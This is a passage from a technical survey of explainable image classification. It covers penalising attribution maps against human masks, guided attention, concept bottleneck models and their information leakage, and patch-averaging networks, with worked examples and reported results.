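The explanations were still useful to people. In one test, judges saw an image, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer, and had to guess whether the model had been right. For activities, they guessed correctly 51.5% of the time without an explanation and 80.5% with one. For questions about images, the explanations raised accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0%. But because the model's answer is an input to the explanation, the explanation can reveal that answer. When the model mistook an activity for vacuuming, its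 explanation justified vacuuming, so anyone who knew the correct activity could tell that the model was wrong without learning why.

The model also contains two heatmaps, the attention mask that it uses to answer and a second mask that it computes for the explanation after the answer is fixed. Park and colleagues compared both with regions that people had marked as evidence, and the explanation mask matched those regions better. For questions about images, the rank correlation was 0.34 for the explanation mask and 0.22 for the answering mask. For activities, it was 0.39 for the explanation mask and 0.01 for the answering mask.

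## Training the attribution map to match a human mask

A network with an attribute branch can correctly identify a duck's features while its class score depends on the lake. The other form of joint training applies the explanation loss to an attribution map of the class score itself, without a separate branch. The program recomputes this map at each training step.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) argue for this approach in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A map computed after training can show that a network recognises ducks by the water, but such tools "cannot correct the problems they reveal". More training on the same labels doesn't help, and the usual precautions against overfitting, such as keeping the weights small, don't favour the bill over the water, whereas a mask does. Ross and colleagues reason that if an explanation faithfully describes a network's behaviour, then making the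 explanation fit expert knowledge should make the behaviour fit that knowledge too. The argument depends on the explanation being faithful, and Dembinsky and colleagues are among those who have tested whether the penalty changes what a network relies on.

### Penalising slopes outside the mask

Ross and colleagues use the input gradient as their attribution map and penalise it only at pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. The gradient on the water around a duck should always be zero, but nobody knows in advance how large it should be on the duck itself. Even on the bill, it may properly be close to zero when the network has more than enough evidence.

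Let A_i be 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other. Squaring the slopes makes positive and negative ones count alike, and adding them up gives the explanation loss:

L_exp = Σ_i ( A_i · g_i )², with g_i = ∂/∂x_i Σ_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability of class k. The training loss is L_task + λ L_exp, plus a small penalty on large weights. Log probabilities worked best in their tests, and summing over the classes was slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone. A photograph without a mask has A_i = 0 everywhere and adds nothing to L_exp, so people don't have to mark every image. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over deleting the marked pixels because people's masks may be imprecise.

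Training on this loss requires differentiating a gradient. To update a weight w, the program needs the slope of L_exp with respect to w, but L_exp already consists of slopes with respect to pixels. For each marked pixel,

∂(g_i²)/∂w = 2 g_i · ∂g_i/∂w

The last factor is a second derivative, which measures how the pixel's slope changes with the weight. To compute it, the program runs the network forwards, runs it backwards to find the pixel slopes, and then backpropagates through both passes. Drucker and Le Cun did this in 1992 to shrink all of a network's input gradients, and called it double backpropagation.

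### One step on two pixels

Consider a linear model with two pixels. Pixel x₁ is 1 if there is a duck's bill, and pixel x₂ is 1 for water and −1 for land. The waterbird score minus the landbird score is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. For a duck on a lake, z = 2 and the probability of waterbird is p = 0.88. A person has marked x₂ as irrelevant.

With two classes, the sum of the log probabilities is log p + log(1 − p), whose slope with respect to z is 1 − 2p. The slope of z with respect to x₂ is w₂. So

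g₂ = (1 − 2p) w₂ = −0.76, and L_exp = 0.58

The classification loss is 0.13, and with λ = 0.2 the penalty adds 0.12. The table gives the slopes of both terms and the weights after a step of size 1.

| Weight | Slope of the classification loss | Slope of 0.2 × L_exp | Sum | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (bill) | −0.119 | 0.064 | −0.055 | 1.055 |
| w₂ | −0.119 | 0.296 | 0.177 | 0.823 |

Without the penalty, both weights would rise to 1.119. A duck on land would still get a score of 1.119 − 1.119 = 0 and a probability of 0.50. With the penalty, its score is 1.055 − 0.823 = 0.232 and its probability is 0.56.

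The penalty also slows the growth of the bill's weight. Because g₂ shrinks as p approaches 0.5, the model can reduce L_exp by becoming less confident as well as by ignoring the background. With λ = 1, this step would lower both weights.

λ is hard to choose in practice. Designers usually pick such settings by their accuracy on held-out images, but if those images contain the same shortcut, this method favours networks that use the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms have similar sizes. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in their test, but a much larger λ left the network no better than guessing.

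### Tests with a known decoy

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without masks, their network classified 96% of ordinary test digits correctly but only 55% of the digits with squares. When they trained it with masks that marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. This is better evidence that the network stopped relying on the squares than an improved attribution map would be, because the shade didn't predict the digit in the test images.

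In another test, two rules classified tiny coloured images equally well, one based on the corners and one on the top row. The network always learned the corner rule unless a penalty on the corners made it learn the other. This required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

These networks were small and fully connected, with no convolutions, and the masks marked exactly the cue the researchers wanted the networks to ignore. Someone masking an ordinary photograph first has to know which parts are irrelevant. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that masks may be hard to specify when the inputs are individual pixels, which mean little to people.

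In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) object that penalising wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach a network the right ones. They also warn that the gradients of the two losses can cancel, so that training slows down or stops at a poor solution. In their tests on small datasets, the penalty of Ross and colleagues rarely beat training on labels alone. In one test, they trained networks on 100 triangles pointing up or down and tested them on pentagons cut from such triangles. Average accuracy was 67.3% with labels alone, 60.5% with the penalty and 85.5% with their own method, which alternates between training on labels and training the features of the whole image to resemble those of the highlighted part. They add that if people already know the shortcut, removing it from the training images is simpler and works better.

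### Guided attention

In *Tell Me Where to Look*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduce the Guided Attention Inference Network (GAIN), which trains the Grad-CAM map instead of the input gradient. They call the maps attention, but these are attribution maps, since the network classifies a photograph without using them.

GAIN's basic version needs no masks. Its purpose is to make the map cover the whole object, because Grad-CAM often highlights only the most distinctive part. During training, the program erases whatever the map A^c for class c highlights in the image I:

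I* = I − T(A^c) ⊙ I

where T is close to 1 where the map exceeds a threshold and close to 0 elsewhere. It then runs the same network on I* and adds the score of class c to the training loss. If the map covers only the duck's bill, the network may still recognise the duck by its feet, and the loss is high. Training can reduce this loss by extending the map to the feet. It can also do so by making the network respond less to feet alone, which changes the classifier as well as the map.

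An extended version adds the loss (A^c − H^c)², which compares the map A^c with a human mask H^c. Unlike the penalty of Ross and colleagues, this loss also penalises a map for missing part of the object. Li and colleagues tested both versions on boats, which were nearly always on water in their training photographs. They collected 50 pictures of boats out of water and 50 of water without boats.

| Test images | Labels only | GAIN without masks | GAIN with 9 boat masks | GAIN with 78 boat masks |
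|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats without water | 42% | 48% | 64% | 84% |
| Water without boats | 30% | 62% | 68% | 84% |
| All 100 | 36% | 55% | 66% | 84% |

The version trained without masks improved mainly on pictures of water with no boat. Li and colleagues suggest that it had learned to look for the boat and the water together, so it rejected water alone but still struggled with a boat on land. The model needed masks in training to separate the two. The test is small, at a hundred pictures, but it does change the background.

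In a second test, the network had to tell which way a nearly symmetrical industrial camera was facing. After training on 700 photographs with labels alone, it was almost perfectly accurate on similar photographs, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, on photographs with new viewpoints and backgrounds. After training with boxes drawn in 40 of the photographs around the markings that show the camera's direction, it classified every test image correctly.

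### Filling the mask or staying inside it

Explanation losses differ in how they score attribution inside the mask. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compares several. Suppose a map has ten cells and the duck's box covers four of them. The table gives three losses for three invented maps, each scaled to a maximum of 1.

| Map | Average distance from the mask | Sum of squares outside the mask | Share of attribution outside the mask |
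|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the bill, 0 elsewhere | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on all four cells of the box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on the bill, 0.5 on one water cell outside | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The first loss is lowest when the map fills the whole box evenly, so it penalizes a map of the bill alone nearly as much as one that also highlights the water. The second follows Ross and colleagues and penalizes only attribution outside the mask. Rao and colleagues recommend the third, which they call the Energy loss. It doesn't constrain which features the network uses inside the box.

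Drawing precise masks pixel by pixel is extremely time-consuming, according to Li and colleagues, and drawing a box is much quicker. But a box around a duck also contains water, and a loss that rewards filling the box pushes the map onto that water. Using the Energy loss, Rao and colleagues trained with only boxes and still got maps that focused on the object. They found that boxes on as little as 1% of the training images could be enough. However, the loss does not penalise a network for using the water inside the box, so with coarse boxes it can still partly rely on the background as a shortcut.

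Automatic masks would take even less work to produce, but the results so far are poor. *CAMAL* (2026) compares training on segmentation masks with training on regions derived from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On pet photographs, a ResNet's maps had an average IoU of 67.1% after training on segmentation masks and 2.5% after training on the CLIP regions. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports that masks from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, guide training less well than masks from a component trained for the task.

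Computing the extra gradients also takes time. To limit this, when photographs contain several kinds of object, Rao and colleagues pick one class at random for each image and penalise only that class's map.

### 224 networks for chest X-rays

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, compare many versions of a Grad-CAM penalty on one kind of CNN, DenseNet-121. They used VinDr-CXR, a public collection of over 18,000 chest X-rays with boxes that radiologists drew around abnormalities. Each network detected one of seven conditions: cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, lung opacity, aortic enlargement, atelectasis, consolidation or pleural thickening. For each condition, they used about 1,000 to 3,000 positive X-rays and as many negative ones.

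The training loss is the classification loss plus α L_exp, where α plays the role of λ and

L_exp = 1 − (salient cells inside the boxes) / (all salient cells)

The salient cells are the half of the Grad-CAM map's cells with the highest values. The penalty applies only to X-rays that show the condition. Faruqui and Dubey don't require the map to fill the boxes, because the disease may occupy only a small part of a box, so a map that filled the box would be too diffuse.

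The formula has two weaknesses. First, if the boxes cover a fifth of the map, at most 40% of the salient cells fit inside them, so the loss can't fall below 0.6. Second, the formula counts cells, and a small change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient descent therefore needs a smooth substitute, which the paper doesn't describe.

Grad-CAM also requires a score to differentiate, and the paper tries seven. With z₁ as the logit for the disease and z₀ as the logit for its absence, the scores are z₁ alone, the difference z₁ − z₀, its absolute value, its square, and the same three quantities calculated from the probabilities. Training without a penalty is the eighth version. Combining these versions with four values of α (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and seven conditions gives 8 × 4 × 7 = 224 networks, including 28 trained without a penalty,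 for which α makes no difference.

The penalty changed accuracy little. In the paper's worked example, a network for pleural effusion trained with the squared logit difference and α = 0.25, the best validation accuracy was about 1% lower than without the penalty. Across all conditions and penalties, the median test accuracy was stable as α rose, but the mean fell slightly and the results became more spread out, so a strong penalty seems to harm some networks while leaving most unaffected. No version was clearly the most accurate, and the squared probability difference was the least reliable.

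The paper scores the maps in three ways and plots the averages.

| Measure | Definition | As α rises from 0.25 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation coverage | Share of boxes in which at least 1% of the pixels are salient | Falls |
| Top-saliency precision | Share of salient pixels that lie inside the boxes | Falls |
| All-saliency precision | Share of the map's total attribution that lies inside the boxes | Rises |

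Faruqui and Dubey interpret this as a trade-off. A weak penalty leaves broad maps that touch most boxes, and a strong one concentrates the attribution but misses some boxes. Networks without a penalty also had high coverage, because their maps spread over much of the X-ray. The fall in top-saliency precision is harder to explain, because L_exp is 1 minus that precision and a larger α should therefore have raised the precision.

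The choice of score seemed to affect the maps more than it affected accuracy. The squared logit difference gave the most consistent maps, z₁ alone gave the worst, and logits beat probabilities. Faruqui and Dubey suggest that logits give more informative gradients because probabilities level off near 0 and 1. However, when a network correctly classifies an X-ray as diseased, all six difference scores rise as z₁ − z₀ rises, so by the chain rule their gradients differ only by a positive factor. The program then scales every map from 0 to 1, which cancels the factor and makes the six maps identical. The reported differences among these six must come from misclassified X-rays, from rounding when gradients are tiny, or from chance.

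All three measures compare the map with the radiologists' boxes, so the improvement is in plausibility, although the paper calls it "spatial faithfulness".

Faruqui and Dubey are more careful in their follow-up, *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), where they write that better alignment with the boxes is not direct evidence of causal faithfulness. Here one network detects 14 abnormalities, and the penalty compares each abnormality's map only with that abnormality's boxes. It also adds up the map's values instead of counting cells. With α = 1, the all-saliency precision of EfficientNet-B1, a CNN, rose from 0.140 to 0.625, and its mean average precision at detecting abnormalities rose from 0.635 to 0.669. They trained each version only once, so the smaller gain, in detection, could be due to chance.

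They also tried three transformers, an alternative to CNNs, and treated Grad-CAM's channel weights as constants during the update to avoid the second derivatives. All-saliency precision still rose, from 0.095 to 0.570 in one transformer, so a penalty can change the maps without double backpropagation.

### Masks, masked predictions and borrowed maps

*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human mask but replaces the gradient map with a search. The program divides the image into 50 regions and selects up to ten that preserve the prediction when visible and weaken it when hidden. If the most influential region lies outside the mask, one loss penalises its effect on the prediction. A second loss penalises any further support from regions selected later that lie outside the mask. Background regions that contribute nothing incur no penalty. The program computes these losses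 only every tenth training step, and only for images that the network already classifies correctly and confidently. It needs no second derivatives, because it computes the losses from the network's outputs on partly hidden images.

*One For All* (Naouar, Vogt and colleagues, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025) uses no human masks. Its network is a transformer that divides an image into 196 patches, outputs each patch's contribution to each class, and computes its prediction from the sum of these contributions. During training, the network also runs on copies of the image with random sets of patches hidden. One loss trains it to classify these partly hidden images correctly. Another trains the contributions from the full image to predict the network's output when patches are hidden, so that the contributions approximate the Shapley values that SHAP uses.

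In *IMPACTX*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025) take the training signal from another model. They train an ordinary classifier and compute a SHAP map of the correct class for every training image. Then they train a second network to reproduce these maps, and a new classifier that uses the features of both networks. This adds an output, but its target is an attribution map that no person has to draw.

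| Study | Target for the explanation | Accuracy without and with it | Test of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Human masks | ResNet-101: 41.2% and 55.9% on Saliency-Bench, 70.3% and 73.1% on ImageNet-S | Overlap with the object rises from 45.3% to 56.0% and from 86.3% to 88.3% |
| Naouar and colleagues | The network's own predictions with patches hidden | Transformer: 88.6% and 88.5%, averaged over nine medical datasets | Better than gradients and attention on all nine when patches are removed or added |
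| Apicella and colleagues | SHAP maps of an earlier classifier | MobileNet: 76.7% and 79.4% on CIFAR-100, 91.1% and 95.8% on STL-10 | Deletion curves for example images |

Little of the gain of almost 15 points on Saliency-Bench comes from the new search. With the same masks, the penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 55.7%, and two Grad-CAM penalties reached 55.4% and 55.3%. Chen and colleagues also trained a network with no explanation loss, using the masks only to blank out the background in some training images, and it reached 56.3%. On ImageNet-S their method beat this control, 73.1% to 70.8%, though one Grad-CAM penalty reached 72.7%. Chen and colleagues warn that overlap with a mask doesn't show that the network depends on the object. Masks can also reflect the annotators' biases or leave out legitimate evidence from the surroundings, which the penalty would then suppress.

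*One For All* tests faithfulness most directly, by measuring how predictions change as patches are removed. But the test resembles the training, which teaches the network to predict the effect of hiding patches, so a good score partly reflects the training. This training doesn't encourage the network to rely on the duck rather than the lake. If the network relied on the lake, it would learn to produce attribution maps that show this accurately, which would help an auditor but wouldn't remove the shortcut.

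*IMPACTX* improved accuracy and beat the Attention Branch Network in all nine combinations of network and dataset. But its second network is nearly a copy of the first, so the combined model is much larger than the one it is compared with. A fair control would be to train both networks together without the SHAP maps. Apicella and colleagues acknowledge that they have tried only one explanation method. They chose to train in two stages mainly to save computation. Copying SHAP maps also can't correct a wrong reason. If the first classifier uses the lake to recognise ducks, its maps highlight the lake, and the second network learns to highlight it too.

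## Making the decision depend on the explanation

A jointly trained network can give the right answer and the right reason without any connection between the two. Suppose the trunk computes two features from each photograph. Feature h₁ is 1 if the bird has a yellow throat and −1 if it doesn't, and feature h₂ is 1 if there is a marsh in the background and −1 if there isn't. One output reports whether the throat is yellow, and the other whether the bird is a common yellowthroat. In the training photographs, the yellowthroats are the only birds with yellow throats and the only birds in marshes, so h₁ and h₂ always agree. Training could then produce

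explanation score = 4h₁ and class score = 4h₂

The table gives the resulting probabilities for two training photographs and two altered ones.

| Photograph | h₁ | h₂ | "Yellow throat" | "Common yellowthroat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellowthroat in a marsh | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Another bird in a garden | −1 | −1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The yellowthroat with its throat recoloured brown | −1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
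| The yellowthroat moved to a garden | 1 | −1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The decision and the explanation are both right on every training photograph. But recolouring the bird's throat flips only the explanation, and moving the bird flips only the decision.

More training on the same photographs wouldn't help. If the class score is ah₁ + bh₂, every pair of weights with a + b = 4 gives the same class scores in training, and therefore the same loss. The explanation loss doesn't contain a or b, so raising λ doesn't favour the throat over the marsh either.

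As with the altered photographs, we can test an explanation by changing the feature it names, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing whether the decision changes. Flipping h₁ from 1 to −1 lowers the class score by 2a. The drop is 8 if the class output uses only the throat and 0 if it uses only the marsh. With a = b = 2, the score falls from 4 to 0 and the probability from 0.98 to 0.50, so the decision depends equally on the throat and the marsh. It is therefore worth changing the background as well.

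*Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes two ways to make such a change. A user can correct the attribute that the network predicted, or edit the image so that the attribute appears or disappears. In a network with parallel outputs, correcting the attribute can't affect the decision, as Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Editing an attribution map after it has been computed can't affect the decision either. In *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability*, Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021) warn that learning both tasks in parallel may decouple decisions from their explanations, so they compute the decision from the explanation.

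### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models that are themselves interpretable. A separate explanation that matched a network perfectly would be equal to the network, making the original unnecessary. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the network in 90% of cases, a user doesn't know which 10% of the explanations to distrust.

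Agreement on the predictions isn't enough either. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the available data. A second model could reproduce most of these predictions using race, and would then explain them by a feature the first model never used.

Rudin criticizes attribution maps for showing which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In one illustration, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical on the same photograph of a dog. Papers that show only the map for the correct class hide this problem.

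The argument about imperfect copies applies best to methods such as LIME, which fit a simpler model to the network's outputs. An attribution map can be exact on a narrower question. HiResCAM, for example, gives each cell's true contribution when a network ends in a single fully connected layer. But it doesn't explain the cell's contents, so Rudin's complaint about maps still applies.

Many people accept black boxes because they expect interpretable models to be less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. A three-rule model based on age, sex and the number of past offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting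 the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate, interpretable models exist. A finite dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model, though that model may still be hard to find.

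Those who prefer flexible networks reply that these networks find patterns nobody thought to look for, and that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build. Rudin reports both arguments and answers that an interpretable model could use the same patterns if its designer made it flexible enough, and that the extra work is worthwhile when errors have serious consequences. The case for flexible networks is stronger for images than for tables, because a pixel, unlike a column such as "age", has no meaning on its own. Koh and colleagues recount that early image models based on named attributes were less accurate than networks trained directly on pixels.

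For images, Rudin recommends prototype networks such as ProtoPNet and reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they come from. Later results are less encouraging. In the bird experiment, ProtoPNet was much less accurate than an ordinary network. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, used default settings to train ProtoPNet and a similar network to detect 14 kinds of finding on chest X-rays. ProtoPNet stayed close to chance, and the other network made meaningful predictions for only a few of the findings. Better tuning might have helped, but the result supports the objection that such models are hard to build.

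### From image to concepts to decision

A concept bottleneck is a network that predicts named concepts, such as "webbed feet", and computes its decision from those predictions alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here g is a CNN that turns image x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and f is a model, usually much smaller, that turns those scores into a decision ŷ. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept and add a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. People have to label concepts for the training images, but not for new ones.

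Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and f to predict the class from the true concepts. The parts meet only when the network classifies a new image.
- Sequential training first teaches g, then trains f on the scores that g produces, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint training minimises L_task + λ L_concept over both parts at once, so the concept scores can also change to improve the final decision.

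They tested these on the CUB bird photographs, with 112 attributes, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, where the network grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs. For the X-rays, the table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), which measures the typical error in grades.

| Network | Knee grade, RMSE | Bird species, error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
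| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Same network without concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Parallel training on concepts, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee images, and the sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. On the bird images, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while using the same labels in a parallel task lowered the error. So the loss came from restricting the network to the concepts.

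In return, a user can correct a concept and see the decision change. Suppose that f computes the waterbird score minus the landbird score as

z = 3 × (webbed feet) + 2 × (flat bill) − 2.5

Reeds hide most of the duck's feet, so g gives webbed feet a score of 0.1 and flat bill 0.9. Then z = −0.4, and the probability of waterbird is 0.40. A birdwatcher who can make out the webbing changes the webbed-feet score to 1, which raises z to 2.3 and the probability to 0.91. In a network with parallel outputs, the same correction would leave the probability at 0.40.

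Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the datasets' labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected attributes in groups, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. They call the bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes. The bird labels are also the same for every bird of a species, so each correction reveals something about the species as well as about the photograph.

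Correcting a bottleneck's concept scores doesn't always reduce the error. In a jointly trained knee network with λ = 0.01, the scores matched the true concepts poorly, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error. Independent bottlenecks gained the most from corrections, because f had learned from true concepts.

Labelling concepts is expensive. Belém and colleagues, who work on payment fraud rather than images, reduced the cost by translating a company's existing rules into concepts. For example, a rule for orders containing risky products became the label "suspicious items". This gave them rough concept labels for millions of transactions, only about 1,300 of which people had labelled by hand. Performance on the decision improved more than fivefold over a network trained on 842 of the hand-labelled transactions. But the rough dataset also contained millions of correct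 fraud labels, which could account for much of that gain.

### Extra information in the concept scores

The decision in a bottleneck depends on the concept scores, but those scores can carry information beyond the concepts, a problem called leakage. Suppose two equally common species both have yellow throats, and the joint loss leads g to give the first a throat score of 0.95 and the second 0.85. Both scores correctly indicate a yellow throat, but f can separate the species with a threshold of 0.90, using a difference that has nothing to do with throats. If a user confirms that the throat is yellow by setting the score to 1, f will choose the first species, even though both have yellow throats.

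*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores give about the class beyond the yes-or-no concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the class, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the scores, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example, knowing that the throat is yellow leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species, and knowing the exact score leaves none. The leakage is one bit, enough to decide the species entirely.

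Information can also leak between concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures this leakage as the information that two predicted concepts share beyond what the true concepts share. If the "webbed feet" score also encodes the shape of the bill, f can still use the old bill shape after someone corrects the bill score.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of leakage by training knee networks with just one concept each. If the bottleneck worked as intended, such a network should do about as well as a model given the true value of that concept. The table gives the RMSE for three of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

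| Source of the concept values | Concept 1 only | Concept 8 only | Concept 10 only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With concept 10 alone, the joint network did almost as well as with all ten, and far better than is possible from the true value of concept 10. Its one "concept" score must have become largely a prediction of the arthritis grade. A radiologist who read it as the severity of one sign would be badly misled. The sequential and independent versions stayed much closer to the true values, because nothing in their training rewards g for predicting the grade.

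On the birds, Margeloiu and colleagues used integrated gradients to measure how much each concept mattered to each decision, and compared the results with those for a model that receives the true concepts. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for the sequential bottleneck and 0.24 for the joint one. So even when a network predicts the concepts accurately, the way it uses them may not match how they relate to the species.

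Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. On the birds, it raises the error from 19.9% to 24.0%. Another remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the class. A bottleneck with unrounded scores was still highly accurate, which must have been due to leakage. With rounding, its accuracy fell to about 0.5, as it should when the concepts are uninformative.

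Rounding also discards legitimate information, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. The method in the 2022 paper therefore runs the concept predictor several times with random units switched off, rounds each result, and averages the rounded values. An uncertain concept then gets an intermediate value. In the paper's tests, accuracy recovered on tasks where uncertainty mattered, and the leakage did not return.

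*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns, however, that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take, even if the scores are rounded. For example, a jointly trained network with 112 yes-or-no outputs could get a few unimportant attributes wrong in a different pattern for each species, and f could learn to identify the species from these patterns. The paper also finds that making the scores uncorrelated doesn't fully prevent leakage, and argues for training that directly minimises the information they share.

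Other remedies assume that there are too few concepts. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), one group of researchers blames leakage on the small size of the bottleneck and adds units without predefined meanings. A designer can also feed the image features directly to f, bypassing the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forbidding such bypasses can substantially reduce task performance. But every bypass or unnamed unit again lets the decision depend on information outside the explanation. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a bypass makes it impossible to correct one concept cleanly, since the image features may also contain information about it.

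### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

Even a bottleneck without leakage guarantees only that the decision depends on the concept scores. In the yellowthroat example, the class output would have to use the "yellow throat" score. But h₁ and h₂ agree throughout training, so g could compute that score from the marsh. If a user corrected the score by hand, the decision would change with it, and the network would seem to pass the test. Recolouring the throat in the photograph would reveal the problem, because neither the score nor the decision would change.

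Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this with attribution maps of individual concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and three kinds of map for "leg color" all missed the leg. Independent training didn't help, which makes sense because it changes how f learns but leaves g with the same labels. This evidence is weak because it comes from a few example images, and Margeloiu and colleagues doubt whether existing maps suit this purpose. The networks of Saralajew and colleagues often used the head to predict attributes of the wings and tail. This evidence is firmer because each score comes from a known patch.

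Koh and colleagues tested how much the background influenced the networks by pasting the CUB birds onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own kind of background in training, such as a forest path, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the joint and independent bottlenecks each misclassified 48.2%. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so it appears on several backgrounds in training, and the background predicts the concept less well than it predicts the species.

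Bottlenecks therefore reduced the reliance on the background here, but probably didn't remove it. The joint bottleneck's error on ordinary CUB photographs was 19.9%, and its concept error more than doubled, from 3.1% to 6.9%, when the backgrounds changed. Pasting the birds onto new backgrounds may itself have caused some of the added error. Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to help. For example, if only one species had a yellow throat, that species' usual background would predict a yellow throat as well as it predicts the species.

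Labelling each photograph separately means that training no longer rewards the network for predicting what is typical of the species. Computing each concept from a small patch lets users check which part of the image it came from. But neither change explains how the network gets from the pixels of a throat to "yellow throat", because that part of a concept bottleneck is still an ordinary CNN.

### A score that is the average of its patches

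Concepts aren't the only form of explanation from which a network can compute its decision. It can also use a map. MedicalPatchNet, by Wienholt and colleagues, divides a 512-by-512 chest X-ray into 64 patches of 64 by 64 pixels and runs the same CNN on each patch separately. For every finding, the CNN gives patch i a logit z_i, and the score for the whole image is the average:

Z = (1/64) Σ_i z_i

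A sigmoid turns Z into a probability. The training labels apply only to whole images, so nobody has to mark where the disease is.

If the duck photograph had only four patches, the waterbird logits might be 6 for the head, 2 for the body, −4 for the shore and 0 for the sky, where a negative value is evidence against the class. The score would be their average, 1, and the probability 0.73. The head contributes exactly 6/4 = 1.5 to the score. Without that contribution, the score would be −0.5 and the probability 0.38.

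The design guarantees that the patch contributions add up to the score and that each contribution depends only on the pixels in its own patch. If someone replaced the shore with a lawn, the head's logit would remain 6. In an ordinary CNN, the cells of the last feature map also depend on pixels outside their own patches. The guarantees hold exactly for the plain map of 64 patches. Wienholt and colleagues also make smoother maps by shifting the X-ray several times and averaging the results, but the original prediction didn't use those shifted copies.

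The map can show that a patch supports "pneumonia" but not which pattern in the patch was responsible, because the CNN is as opaque within a patch as any other CNN. If it uses the characteristic contrast of one hospital's X-rays as a shortcut, the map won't reveal this, because the contrast affects all the patches similarly and the map looks even. The design also can't combine evidence from distant parts of the image. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of pulmonary congestion, which often involves both an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs.

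Using patches reduced accuracy only slightly. They trained on 223,414 X-rays and compared the result with the same CNN applied to whole images. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random X-ray with the finding scores higher than a random one without it. The average AUC over ten findings was 0.907 with patches and 0.908 with whole images. Over all 14 findings, it was 0.902 with patches and 0.911 with whole images, and pneumonia detection was noticeably worse with patches. The gap was slightly larger on everyday photographs with several objects, where context matters more.

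The most highlighted point fell inside the radiologists' outline of the disease in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 81.4% for a radiologist. But a variant of Grad-CAM overlapped better with the outlines in cases where both the map and the outline marked something. Both results measure plausibility, and Wienholt and colleagues warn against judging explanations by plausibility alone.

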